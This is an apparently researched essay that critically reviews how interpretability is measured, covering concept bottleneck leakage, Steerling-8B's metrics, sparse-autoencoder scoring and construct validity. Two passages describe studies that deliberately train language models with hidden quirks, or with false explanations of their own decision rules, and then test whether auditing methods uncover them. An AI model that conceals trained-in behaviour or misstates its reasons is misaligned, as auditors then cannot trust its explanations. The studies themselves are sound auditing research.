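The gap between VLG-CBM and random concepts suggests that training its concept layer adds useful information. But a low NEC doesn't eliminate leakage, since random concepts reach 67.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. One likely reason is that the final layer can use the few most useful of 1,024 random concepts for each class. With a different backbone on the bird pictures, random concepts reached 68.9%, above LF-CBM's 53.5% and fairly close to VLG-CBM's 75.8%.

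The comparison also puts LM4CV at a disadvantage, because LM4CV connects every concept to every class. With an NEC of 5, it has only five concepts in total, while the other models can use a different five for each class. LM4CV's low accuracy may reflect the small number of concepts more than their quality.

The random baseline shows how much accuracy is possible without meaningful concepts, but it doesn't measure how much a particular trained model leaks. Srivastava and colleagues describe another measure, which is how fast accuracy falls as the concepts with the largest contributions are removed. A fast fall means the model depends on a few variables, but those variables could still contain hidden information. A more direct test would check whether the "sports" variable still predicts gender among texts that are equally about sports.

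### Steerling-8B

Most concept bottleneck models are classifiers with at most a few thousand concepts. Madsen and colleagues built a much larger bottleneck into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters (learned numbers). Just before the final layer, the model splits its list of activations at each token, h, into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The known part, k, is a sum of directions for named concepts, each multiplied by how active the concept is. The unnamed part, u, is a similar sum for concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. The final layer is linear, so the logit for an output token y also splits exactly into three:

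logit = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the final layer's list of weights for that token.

Steerling-8B has 33,732 known concepts. Guide Labs chose them before training the model, so this number doesn't describe what the model learned. To build the list, a language model tagged 44 million short passages, producing about 14 million different tags. A program grouped similar tags, and the language model named each group. The researchers then removed incoherent groups and merged those that were nearly the same.

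Nine people then checked a sample of 100 concepts by looking at the words most strongly associated with each. In 55% of their responses they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they called the words incoherent or noisy. In a blind comparison of names for 34 concepts, raters gave the language model's names an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people. The names are therefore good on average, but people may not recognise all 33,732 concepts.

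The model also has 101,196 unnamed concepts, three times the number of known ones. This was another design choice, and a small trial with five times as many brought no measurable gain. After the second stage of training, each logit depends on at most 32 known and 128 unnamed concepts, so an explanation could contain 160 concepts, most of them unnamed.

### Four metrics for the bottleneck

Guide Labs score the bottleneck with four metrics. The concept loss measures how well the model detects the known concepts. The training labels apply to whole passages, so the model's probabilities for individual tokens have to give one probability for the passage:

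p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If a passage has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 for "tax law", then p = 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.90. The concept loss is the average over all known concepts of

−[y ln(p) + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where y is 1 if the passage has that label and 0 if it doesn't. Here a correct label of "tax law" gives −ln(0.90) = 0.11.

Steerling-8B's concept loss of 0.002 may be less impressive than it looks. Almost all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage, so a model can get a low average loss by giving every concept a tiny probability. In one test, the program that labelled the training text assigned about eight concepts to each passage. If that is typical, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8/33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002.

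The independence loss measures whether the known and unnamed parts carry overlapping information. Let K and U be tables of the known and unnamed parts, with one row for each of M tokens and d columns, after subtracting each column's average. Then

independence loss = ‖UᵀK‖² / (d² × (M − 1))

where ‖UᵀK‖² multiplies every column of U by every column of K, adds up each product over the tokens, and sums the squares of the results. A loss of 0 means that there is no linear relation between the two parts.

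Suppose there is one column and three tokens, with known values of 1, 2 and 3. If the unnamed values are 2, 4 and 6, the loss is 4²/2 = 8. If they are 4, 1 and 4, the loss is 0, even though the known value still determines the unnamed one. The loss is also hard to compare between models, since doubling all the activations multiplies it by 16.

Concept contribution is the share of the logit's parts that comes from concepts and not from the residual:

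contribution = (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

If the known concepts contribute 1, the unnamed concepts 6 and the residual 1, the concepts' contribution is 7/8, or 0.875. It would be the same if the known concepts contributed 6 and the unnamed concepts 1, although that explanation would be much easier to understand. Taking absolute values can also hide cancellation. If the three parts are +5, −5 and +1, the concepts cancel out and the residual supplies the whole logit, but the contribution is still 10/11, or about 0.91.

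Known concept alignment measures whether a concept's direction makes relevant words more likely. Guide Labs multiply the direction by the final layer's weights to find the tokens whose logits it raises most. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how well these tokens match the concept's name and description. For "academic publishers", tokens such as "Wiley", "ISBN" and "paperback" would count as relevant. The score is the average rating over a random sample of known concepts. The same language model also named the concepts, so any quirk in how it interprets a name could raise the score.

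### Results and the trend with compute

Guide Labs report the four metrics after each stage of training. Pretraining used 1.2 trillion tokens, and a second stage called mid-training used another 150 billion, with more mathematics and code. The last stage taught the model to follow instructions:

| | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
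| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Alignment (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The contribution of 0.876 means that known and unnamed concepts together account for almost 88% of the combined size of the logit's parts. Because some of these concepts are unnamed, people can't necessarily name the reasons for 88% of a prediction. Guide Labs don't report the share from known concepts alone, which a count of human-recognisable concepts would need.

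Contribution is also easy to raise by changing the model's design. In a trial with a smaller model, removing the residual raised contribution to exactly 1, because information had no other route through the model. Removing it also made the model worse at predicting text, so the researchers kept the residual.

An alignment of 3.77 is just below 4, the score the judge is told to give when tokens mostly fit the concept. Guide Labs note that the original training objective doesn't directly reward alignment, which makes alignment the most independent of the four metrics. But during mid-training they added short phases that reward the model for producing words associated with a concept when they activate that concept. This could have contributed to the small rise from 3.73.

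Those phases provide some evidence that the model uses its known concepts. Guide Labs added a concept's direction to the activations while the model wrote, and a language model rated how strongly the concept appeared in the text, from 0 to 2. Before mid-training, the average rating over 72 concepts was 0.03 without the added direction and 1.07 with it. After mid-training, the average with the added direction was 1.25. But adding a concept's direction this strongly doesn't show how much the model relies on the concept in ordinary text.

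To find out whether interpretability improves with scale, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with the same list of concepts at four levels of compute. Some predicted the next token, like most language models, and others filled in masked tokens, like Steerling-8B. All four metrics improved with compute in both groups. The researchers fitted each metric m to a curve of the form

m = e ± A × C^(−β)

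where C is the amount of compute, e is the value that the metric approaches, and A and β set the size and speed of the improvement.

Compute explained about half to three quarters of the variation in each metric, a modest fit. Using model size and training data as separate predictors raised this to between 62% and 94%. Larger models mainly had better concept and independence losses, while more data mainly improved alignment.

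Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest models used to fit the curves. The curves predicted a contribution of 0.915 and an alignment of 3.87, and the model fell slightly short of both. Its independence loss after mid-training was better than predicted, at 1.55 instead of 2.16.

Part of the trend may come from using the same long list of concepts for every model. The bottleneck makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling-8B. Very small models may score badly because they can't learn so many concepts, in which case the trend would be weak evidence about models that are already large. The metrics also didn't improve steadily during Steerling-8B's training. Alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of pretraining and then fell back, and the independence loss rose sharply in the final third. Guide Labs attribute the rise to their training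 schedule, including the very high share of masked tokens late in the run.

### Comparing Steerling-8B with other models

An ordinary transformer isn't divided into known, unnamed and residual parts, so nobody can calculate these four scores for it. Researchers could fit a concept layer to its activations after training, but the scores would then depend on how well they fitted the layer. The results therefore can't show that Steerling-8B is more interpretable than a standard model of the same size.

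Guide Labs also designed the metrics for its own architecture, and training directly reduces two of them, the concept loss and the independence loss. A third part of the training objective shrinks the residual, which raises the contribution. Good scores show that training achieved what its designers intended, but a different kind of interpretable model might score badly for reasons unrelated to how well people understand it.

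None of the four metrics reliably detects leakage within a named concept. A "sports" variable that also encodes gender could still identify sports passages, have no linear relation to the unnamed concepts, contribute to the logit and favour words about sports. Guide Labs tried to prevent leakage by replacing the model's concept activations with the correct labels during training, so that the output couldn't depend on anything hidden in them. They did this all the time at first and half the time later in pretraining, then phased it out during mid-training. The finished model could therefore have learned to pass extra information through its named concepts.

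The metrics are more useful for comparing models that share the same bottleneck and list of concepts, as Guide Labs did in their study of scale. If one model listed 1,000 concepts and another listed 33,732, the first might have to rely far more on its unnamed concepts, yet both could have the same contribution score.

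## Whether a score reflects the model or the measuring procedure

If a network with random weights scores as high as a trained one, the score doesn't show that the trained network has learned anything. If switching explanation methods reverses the ranking of two networks, the ranking may only reflect how well each network suits the method used. If retraining a network the same way changes its score a lot, the score describes one training run, not the architecture or training method. A score used to rank models should pass all three checks.

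Much of the evidence comes from features that sparse autoencoders extract from language models, because language models can score these features by the thousand.

### Sparse autoencoders and automated scoring

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

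A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these combinations. It is a small network that learns to approximate a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a feature's direction, each f is how active that feature is on the current input, and b is a constant. The encoder computes the f values, and the decoder holds the directions. Training rewards an accurate approximation but allows only a few features to be active at once. In the earlier example with snow and bright light, the autoencoder would ideally learn the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) and describe the activations (5, 2) as 3 of the first plus 2 of the second. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

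Nobody can describe so many features by hand. Instead, a language model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a description of it. A language model then scores the description on other texts, usually in one of these ways:

- Simulation: the scorer predicts the feature's activation at each token from the description. The score is the correlation with the real activations.
- Detection: the scorer decides which texts activate the feature.
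- Fuzzing: the scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.

Guessing gives about 0 for simulation and 0.5 for the other two. A network's score is the average over a sample of its features.

### Trained and random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, revised in 2026, tested whether these scores depend on what a network has learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

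- the trained model;
- the model before training, with its original random weights;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token;
- a noise control, which is the trained model with new random numbers in place of a token's embedding every time the token appears.

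Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored descriptions for 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection gave similar results. In the smallest models, random networks scored lower than trained ones, but the gap narrowed in larger models. Training some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text didn't change the overall pattern. An untrained vision network had also scored above chance on the Machine Interpretability Score.

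Fuzzing scores also rose with model size in every version except the noise control. Because the scores rose for random networks too, the trend in trained models is not enough to show that larger language models are more interpretable. Heap and colleagues suggest that the increase may come from the autoencoders. They gave each autoencoder 64 times as many features as the layer has channels, so larger models got larger autoencoders, whose features could be more specific.

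### Features that respond to one token

Many features of the random networks respond to a single token, which makes them easy to describe. One feature of an untrained network was active on "papers" in texts about abrasive papers, student papers and vehicle papers. A scorer needs only the description "the word papers" to predict when the feature is active. A feature in the ninth layer of the trained network, by contrast, responded to "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development.

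Heap and colleagues measured this difference with token entropy:

entropy = −(sum of p ln p over all tokens)

where p is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on a given token. A feature active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on four tokens has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39.

Entropy did separate the networks. In the trained models it rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks it was generally lower and didn't rise this way. But entropy can't replace the fuzzing score, because the noise control, whose features are active on unrelated tokens, also had consistently high entropy. Only the trained network had features with both high entropy and high fuzzing scores. The share of such features might therefore be a better basis for comparing networks than the average of either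 measure.

Bricken and colleagues' automated scores had earlier shown a clearer difference between a trained one-layer transformer and a random one. Their random network also had many single-token features, but they couldn't find sensible interpretations for its other features. Their findings are compatible with the later results, since Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for small random networks.

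### Whether random networks are really readable

One reply is that the scores are right and random networks do contain simple, readable structure. Suppose a layer's input is made up of two features, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂. If the layer multiplies its input by a matrix of random weights W, the output is

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂)

The directions have changed, but the amounts z₁ and z₂ are the same, so an autoencoder can still be trained to find them. "Papers" enters the network as the same list of numbers every time, and some of that pattern is still recognisable after it passes through random weights. The noise control removes this regularity, which would explain why it scores near chance.

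Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested small random networks with a ReLU. The networks seemed to preserve the structure of their inputs, but they also made pure noise easier to describe with a few features, so some of the structure in their outputs may come from the random networks themselves. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

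The reply is convincing for single features. If a feature responds only to "papers", then "the word papers" describes it correctly, whether or not the network has learned anything. A measure can also be fair without scoring a trained network higher than a random one, since the trained network's features may be more complex.

But to understand the whole random network, people also need to know how it combines its readable features, as with the two scene classifiers that share a snow unit and a tree unit. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that people can understand a trained network's computation, even if every description is correct.

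### Randomising the explanation method

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another they fixed the encoder's weights at random values, which largely determine when each feature is active. In a third, the decoder's directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

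On Gemma 2 2B, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also did about as well at identifying known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and at making targeted changes to the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

The third version is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have 36% of its squared length in a new, learned direction. Even so, a high score evidently doesn't require the autoencoder to find the features the network uses.

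An experiment with artificial data supports this. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known features and trained four types of autoencoder on them. When some features were much more common than others, all four types reconstructed 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders recovered mainly the most common features, so a network's rarer concepts could be missing from its score entirely.

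### Changing the texts and the scorer

Scores also need to be repeatable. van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

If the variance between features is 0.03 and the same feature's scores have a variance of 0.01 across repeats, the ICC is 0.75, which counts as good. These are some of the results for Pythia-160M:

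| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Model that writes the descriptions | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the descriptions | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Scores can legitimately change when the text collection changes, because some features are specific to computer code or encyclopedia articles. Scores should change very little between random samples of the same collection. But for simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as chance would predict.

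Rankings of networks rely on averages, which are steadier. Across four text collections, the average detection score ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688. But the average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705, which is enough to reverse a close ranking of two networks tested on different texts.

### Shortcuts in the scoring data

Repeating a measurement under different settings can't reveal a flaw present in every setting. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for such a flaw by checking whether simple rules could get high scores without using the descriptions.

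Chen studied 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for features, covering 500 features of GPT-2 small. Each run mixes texts that activate a feature with texts that don't. In an activating text, the program marks only tokens with at least 30% of the text's maximum activation. In each of the other texts, the number of marks equals the average number of tokens with any activation per activating text. Suppose a feature is active on four tokens per activating text but reaches the 30% threshold on only two. The activating texts then have two marks and the others have four, so the number of marks reveals which texts activate the feature.

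A rule that was given how many marks the non-activating texts had, and answered "no" for any text with that number, achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. A rule that had to infer the number from the run reached 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs with features of a Gemma model, its advantage was too uncertain to confirm.

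The simulation data allowed a different shortcut because most of the stored texts are 17 tokens long and centred on the feature's strongest activation. Predicting a high activation on the middle token and none elsewhere gave an average correlation of 0.732 without any description.

The existence of these shortcuts doesn't prove that the language models used them. Chen changed the marks in the fuzzing data so that both kinds of text followed the same pattern. The counting rule's accuracy fell to 0.499, but that of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. The noise control also suggests that the scorer didn't rely on the marks in the random-network tests, because it would then probably have scored above chance on noise as well.

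Chen also tested whether the middle-token shortcut changes which features score highest. For 49 features, scores on the stored texts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with scores on texts cut at random positions, and the test didn't show that the shortcut had changed the order. But this is weak evidence that the order is unaffected, because the test also failed to detect a shortcut that Chen had deliberately added to half of the features. Chen recommends reporting every score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the description. A fuzzing score of 0.84 means much less if counting marks gives 0.97 than if it gives 0.50.

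### Features that matter most

Like the averages over units discussed earlier, averages over features also give every feature the same weight. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined whether this hides problems in the features that matter most. They evaluated more than 600 sparse autoencoders and sampled over 28,000 features. A feature's dominance is its average share of the total activation of all features. In the median autoencoder, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, accounted for 7.8% of the activation.

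One study scored each feature by showing a language model the feature's description and three texts, on which its activation was low, medium and high. The model had to order the texts by activation, which random guessing would do correctly 17% of the time. This is a stricter test than asking only whether the feature is active. In a trial with 80 artificial features, the ordering task gave the correct description a higher score than one that swapped medium and high activation for all 80. Scores based only on whether a feature is active ranked the correct description higher for at most 22.

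The most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the rest, and 65.2% of the autoencoders had a gap in this direction. The gap persisted when Zhang and Wang compared features that were active equally often. It is small overall, but it can affect comparisons, as two types of autoencoder show:

| | Most dominant quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Least dominant quarter | Average |
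|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 64.6% | 63.1% |
| Gated | 60.8% | 57.8% | 58.9% | 60.6% | 59.5% |

TopK scores higher on the plain average but lower on the features that contribute most to the activations. Zhang and Wang compared autoencoders, but the same reversal could happen between two language models.

Dominant features were also more often redundant, meaning their decoder directions were nearly the same as another feature's. In the median autoencoder, they had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average feature. For example, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose", yet adding either direction to the activations made the same next token more likely. Each might get a clear description and a good score, and a count of described features would treat them as two concepts, although the network does much the same thing with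 both.

### Changing the explanation method

The logit lens works better on some language models than others. It applies a model's final layer to activations from an earlier layer, to see which words the model would predict if it stopped there. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, note that the method works reasonably well for GPT-2, but in their example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

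The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues applies a learned correction to each layer's activations before decoding them, and it produced sensible predictions from GPT-Neo's earlier layers. A ranking based on the logit lens would have put GPT-Neo below GPT-2 largely because the logit lens decodes GPT-Neo's earlier layers poorly. A learned correction could add patterns that the network doesn't use. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues removed the directions that most influenced the tuned lens, and found that these also tended to have an unusually large influence on the network's own output.

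### Sixty-one models with known quirks

*The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026) compares 61 small language models that the researchers trained from OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each model has one of three quirks: it treats false facts about baking cakes as true, favors Italian food, or mentions submarines whenever the subject is military.

The researchers used seven training methods. Some models imitated conversations that showed the quirk, some learned from invented documents that mentioned it, and others learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers tried each of these three approaches with and without unrelated text mixed in, making six methods. The seventh built the quirk into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a real model might acquire one.

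A stronger quirk would be easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. With a few exceptions, the rates were within 6 percentage points of the seventh method's. They then applied four techniques:

- An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- Steering, which adds the average difference between the quirky model's activations and the original model's while the model writes. Another model then guesses the quirk from the resulting text.
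- The logit lens.
- The Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers.

Interpretability varied widely between models with the same quirk, and the ranking of the training methods rarely carried over to another quirk or starting model. The main exception was the seventh method, which gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for the activation oracle and steering in nearly every case. Submarine models trained on synthetic examples were also less interpretable than those trained with the same methods on existing text.

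Mixing in unrelated text had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, it lowered accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference in the other four.

The researchers trained another 96 models to imitate the outputs of quirky models. The activation oracle identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these imitators, compared with 41.1% in the directly trained models. The researchers suggest that direct training leaves traces of its unnatural data, while imitators learn the quirk only from another model's ordinary answers.

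If that is right, a high score may partly reflect how obvious the traces of training are, not how easily people could understand the quirk's mechanism. All four techniques look for signs of the quirk, and none requires an account of how the model produces it. Still, as in the rotation experiment, models that behave alike can differ greatly in what a technique reveals.

The scores barely changed in most cases when the researchers trained the OLMo cake models on the same data in two other orders. This suggests that the differences between training methods aren't just due to chance. But the techniques rarely identified the cake quirk, so its scores had little room to vary. The test also changed only the order of the data, and models trained from different starting weights could differ more.

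The ranking was less stable when the researchers changed how they used a technique. The activation oracle gave very different scores to different Italian-food models when the original model was available for comparison, but roughly equal scores when it wasn't. An auditor who has only the finished model might therefore find no difference between models that look very different to their developer.

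### Comparing methods with outputs alone

A good score may also reflect how much a model's outputs reveal, even if the explanation method contributes nothing. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each version was trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten facts. Some versions also learned to explain the rule truthfully, others learned to explain it falsely, and the rest learned no explanation.

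A language model saw ten decisions by each version, sometimes along with the output of one interpretability method. It guessed the rule, and a second language model used this guess to predict the remaining 90 decisions. These are some of the average accuracies:

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation learned | True explanation learned | False explanation learned |
|---|---|---|---|
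| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

RelP traces the output back through the network to estimate how much each fact contributed. It improved on the decisions alone by about 4 to 6 points. Plain gradients helped less, and the last three methods gave no reliable gain. Asking the model to explain itself worked best when it had learned to give truthful explanations, and slightly reduced accuracy when it had learned to give misleading ones.

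Zhong and colleagues then checked what the methods' importance scores depended on in 80 of the car-buying models. For RelP, whether a fact was part of the hidden rule explained a further 56% of the variance in scores, after accounting for which fact it was and its value. For the logit lens, being part of the rule explained only a further 2%, while which fact it was explained 47%. The logit lens scored some facts higher than others largely regardless of the rule the model had learned.

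The models' rules affected the observer's accuracy far more than the choice of interpretability method. Among the models that had learned no explanation, accuracy with only the ten decisions fell from 94.4% for rules with one fact to 57.2% for rules with four. With RelP, it fell from 96.6% to 60.8%. Ranking these models by how well an observer predicts them would therefore give much the same order without any interpretability method.

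Subtracting the accuracy an observer reaches from outputs alone isolates what a method adds, but the difference isn't a clean measure of interpretability. RelP's gain was 2.2 points for rules with one fact, 6.5 for two, 6.4 for three and 3.6 for four. The gain was small for the simplest models, those with one-fact rules, because ten decisions already reveal most of the rule. For rules with four facts, RelP still greatly improved the observer's ability to identify the right facts, but predicting decisions also required knowing the exact cut-offs and combinations.

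## Whether the criteria form a valid joint measure

A score can pass all the checks in the previous section and still measure the wrong thing. A bathroom scale gives nearly the same reading every morning, but that reading is a poor measure of height. Several researchers have combined criteria such as agreement, faithfulness and simplicity into one total per model, and that total may measure something other than interpretability.

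### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem with traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. They call such a trait a construct, and a test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect the construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes an invented test whose scores correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense a person is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. If the test measured academic ambition instead, its scores should also correlate with social class and career goals, but they don't. Together, these results are hard to explain unless the test measures anxiety, though no single correlation proves that it does.

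Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply this approach to computer systems. Four of the seven aspects of validity that they distinguish matter most for interpretability:

- Content validity: the score covers everything relevant that the word means, and nothing else.
- Convergent validity: the score correlates with other good measures of the same construct.
- Discriminant validity: the score correlates with measures of other constructs only as far as the constructs are themselves related.
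- Predictive validity: the score predicts things that should go with the construct but aren't part of the score.

One example is a model that selected American patients for extra medical care. It predicted the future cost of each patient's care and used that as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients with the same needs, and only 18% of the patients selected were Black. A cost prediction can be accurate and still be a poor measure of need. Similarly, an agreement score can accurately measure the overlap between two heat maps without measuring whether anyone understands the model.

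The natural test of predictive validity for an interpretability measure is whether it predicts how well people work with a model. Agreement has predicted this poorly so far. It barely correlated with how well people located features in the six networks that Colin and colleagues tested.

### The argument for combining the criteria

The argument for a joint measure runs as follows:

1. Nobody understands a model unless its reasons make sense to them, so agreement is necessary.
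2. Nobody understands a model through a false account of it, so faithfulness is necessary.
3. Nobody understands an account whose parts they can't recognise, so human-recognisable concepts are necessary.
4. Each criterion blocks a failure that the other two allow.
5. Therefore, a valid measure of interpretability must combine all three.

The first premise is false if "make sense" means "match the reasons people would give". The watermark classifier is one counterexample. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) gives another, a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. This rule is easy to learn, although it conflicts with what people know about the weather. The paper separates how easy a model is to read from how well it fits existing knowledge, but counts both as aspects of interpretability. It also argues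 that a model which conflicts with the user's knowledge will have little practical value to them. That seems wrong for someone looking for faults, who would find it useful to learn that a weather model relies on whether the date is odd or even.

The second premise is true if the explanation must be short enough to read, since the full list of weights is always faithful. But a score meant to measure faithfulness can rise even when the explanation is wrong. In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) used LIME to explain how a small decision tree identified the copyist of a page from a 12th-century Bible. LIME's simple model scored 0.13 for its fit to the tree's outputs, where 1 is perfect. When they replaced three of the ten input features with a meaningless value, LIME's explanation presented some evidence for the tree's answer as evidence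 against it, or the reverse, yet the fit score rose to 0.39.

The third premise is roughly right, although people can also learn new concepts, as radiologists do. But it doesn't support counting concepts, because having more of them doesn't make a model easier to understand. It better supports measuring the share of a prediction that recognisable concepts account for.

Faithfulness and recognisable concepts prevent different failures, as the fourth premise requires. Faithfulness excludes explanations that are readable but false, and recognisable concepts exclude accurate lists of meaningless weights. Agreement, however, excludes models whose reasons are accurate and readable but odd. People can understand these models, even if the reasoning is bad.

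The three criteria can also miss how a network's parts combine. The two scene classifiers that combine the same snow and tree units differently could have equally faithful explanations and the same number of concepts. Even if one classifier's rule were much more complicated, the three scores might not reflect it unless the faithfulness score limited the length of the explanation. The proposed total therefore has weak content validity, because it includes something that understanding doesn't require and can omit the complexity of the rule.

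Someone could keep agreement with experts as a criterion by using "interpretable" in a wider sense that includes having good reasons. Doctors may well want this. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) scores whether a medical prediction relies on features that clinical experts would expect. It then takes a weighted sum of this score and scores for how simple the model's structure is and how accurate the explanations of individual predictions are. The total may help a hospital choose which model to buy. But a model could gain points because its reasoning improved, even if it became no easier to understand.

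### Six hard cases

Extreme models show where each criterion goes wrong. Two such models are a constant classifier, which labels every picture "ship", and a lookup table, which stores a million photographs with their labels. The lookup table returns the stored label if a new picture exactly matches a stored one, and "unknown" otherwise.

| Model | Can people understand it? | Agreement | Faithfulness | Concepts |
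|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark classifier | Yes | Too low | Correct | Too low if more concepts count as better |
| Constant classifier | Yes | Undefined | Undefined or too low in deletion tests | Too low |
| Rotated network | As well as the original, once someone undoes the rotation | Correct | Correct | Too low |
| Random network | Some parts, but not the whole | Usually low, as it should be | Probably low for short explanations, as it should be | Can be too high |
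| Lookup table | Each answer, but no general pattern | Undefined | Too high | Correctly low |
| Leaking concept model | Less well than it seems | Can be too high | Too high if nobody checks the names | Too high |

A constant classifier is the easiest model to predict, but the usual formulas don't score it properly. Its heat map is blank, so there is no ranking of pixels to compare with people's. Deleting any part of the picture doesn't change its output, so its deletion score is 0. That score can't be rescaled, because the formula divides by the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, which are both 0. The classifier also uses no concepts. Only the test that compares predicted with observed changes scores it correctly, since someone who predicts no change will always be right.

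In the rotated network, only the concept count changes. The new count is too low for someone who knows the rotation, but fair for someone who has to read the units one by one.

Random networks can score well on concepts because many of their features respond to a single word. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) gives a reason to accept such scores. It treats interpretability as mainly a property of a model's form rather than of its particular weights, so a trained network and a random one with the same architecture would be about equally interpretable. This view fits linear regression, which is equally easy to follow whatever its coefficients, but it fits networks less well. The sparse and dense story models had the same architecture, yet short rules described far more of the sparse model's nonzero weights.

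The criteria give the lookup table too much credit for faithfulness. The explanation "This picture matches stored picture 48,213, which has the label 'ship'" is short and exactly true, and people can use it to predict what will happen if a pixel changes. But a million such explanations would teach them nothing about what the ships have in common. A measure of total size would reveal this problem, as it does for a large decision tree with short paths.

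The leaking model is the most serious problem for a joint measure. Suppose its "sports" variable also encodes gender. People would expect an article about football to count as sports, so agreement is high. The variable's contribution to the output is exact, so faithfulness looks high too, and "sports" adds one to the concept count. If the model scores 0.9 on all three criteria, any average of them is also 0.9. Combining scores helps only when one criterion detects a flaw that another misses. None of these three detects the leak, so someone has to test directly whether the variable carries hidden information.

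### Whether the scores reflect one property

If agreement, faithfulness and concepts all reflected one underlying property, models that did well on one would tend to do well on the others. There is little direct evidence on whether they do, and most of it concerns explanations that language models write for their own answers.

In *LExT*, Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025) scored six language models on two sets of medical questions. For plausibility, their term for agreement, they measured how similar a model's explanation was to an expert's and how consistent it stayed when they repeated or reworded the question. For faithfulness, they averaged three tests, such as whether the model reported that it lacked information after they removed words it had listed as essential. Across the six models, the published plausibility and faithfulness scores correlate at about 0.37 on questions about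 pain treatment and 0.79 on questions about medical research. Six models are too few to reliably distinguish either correlation from zero.

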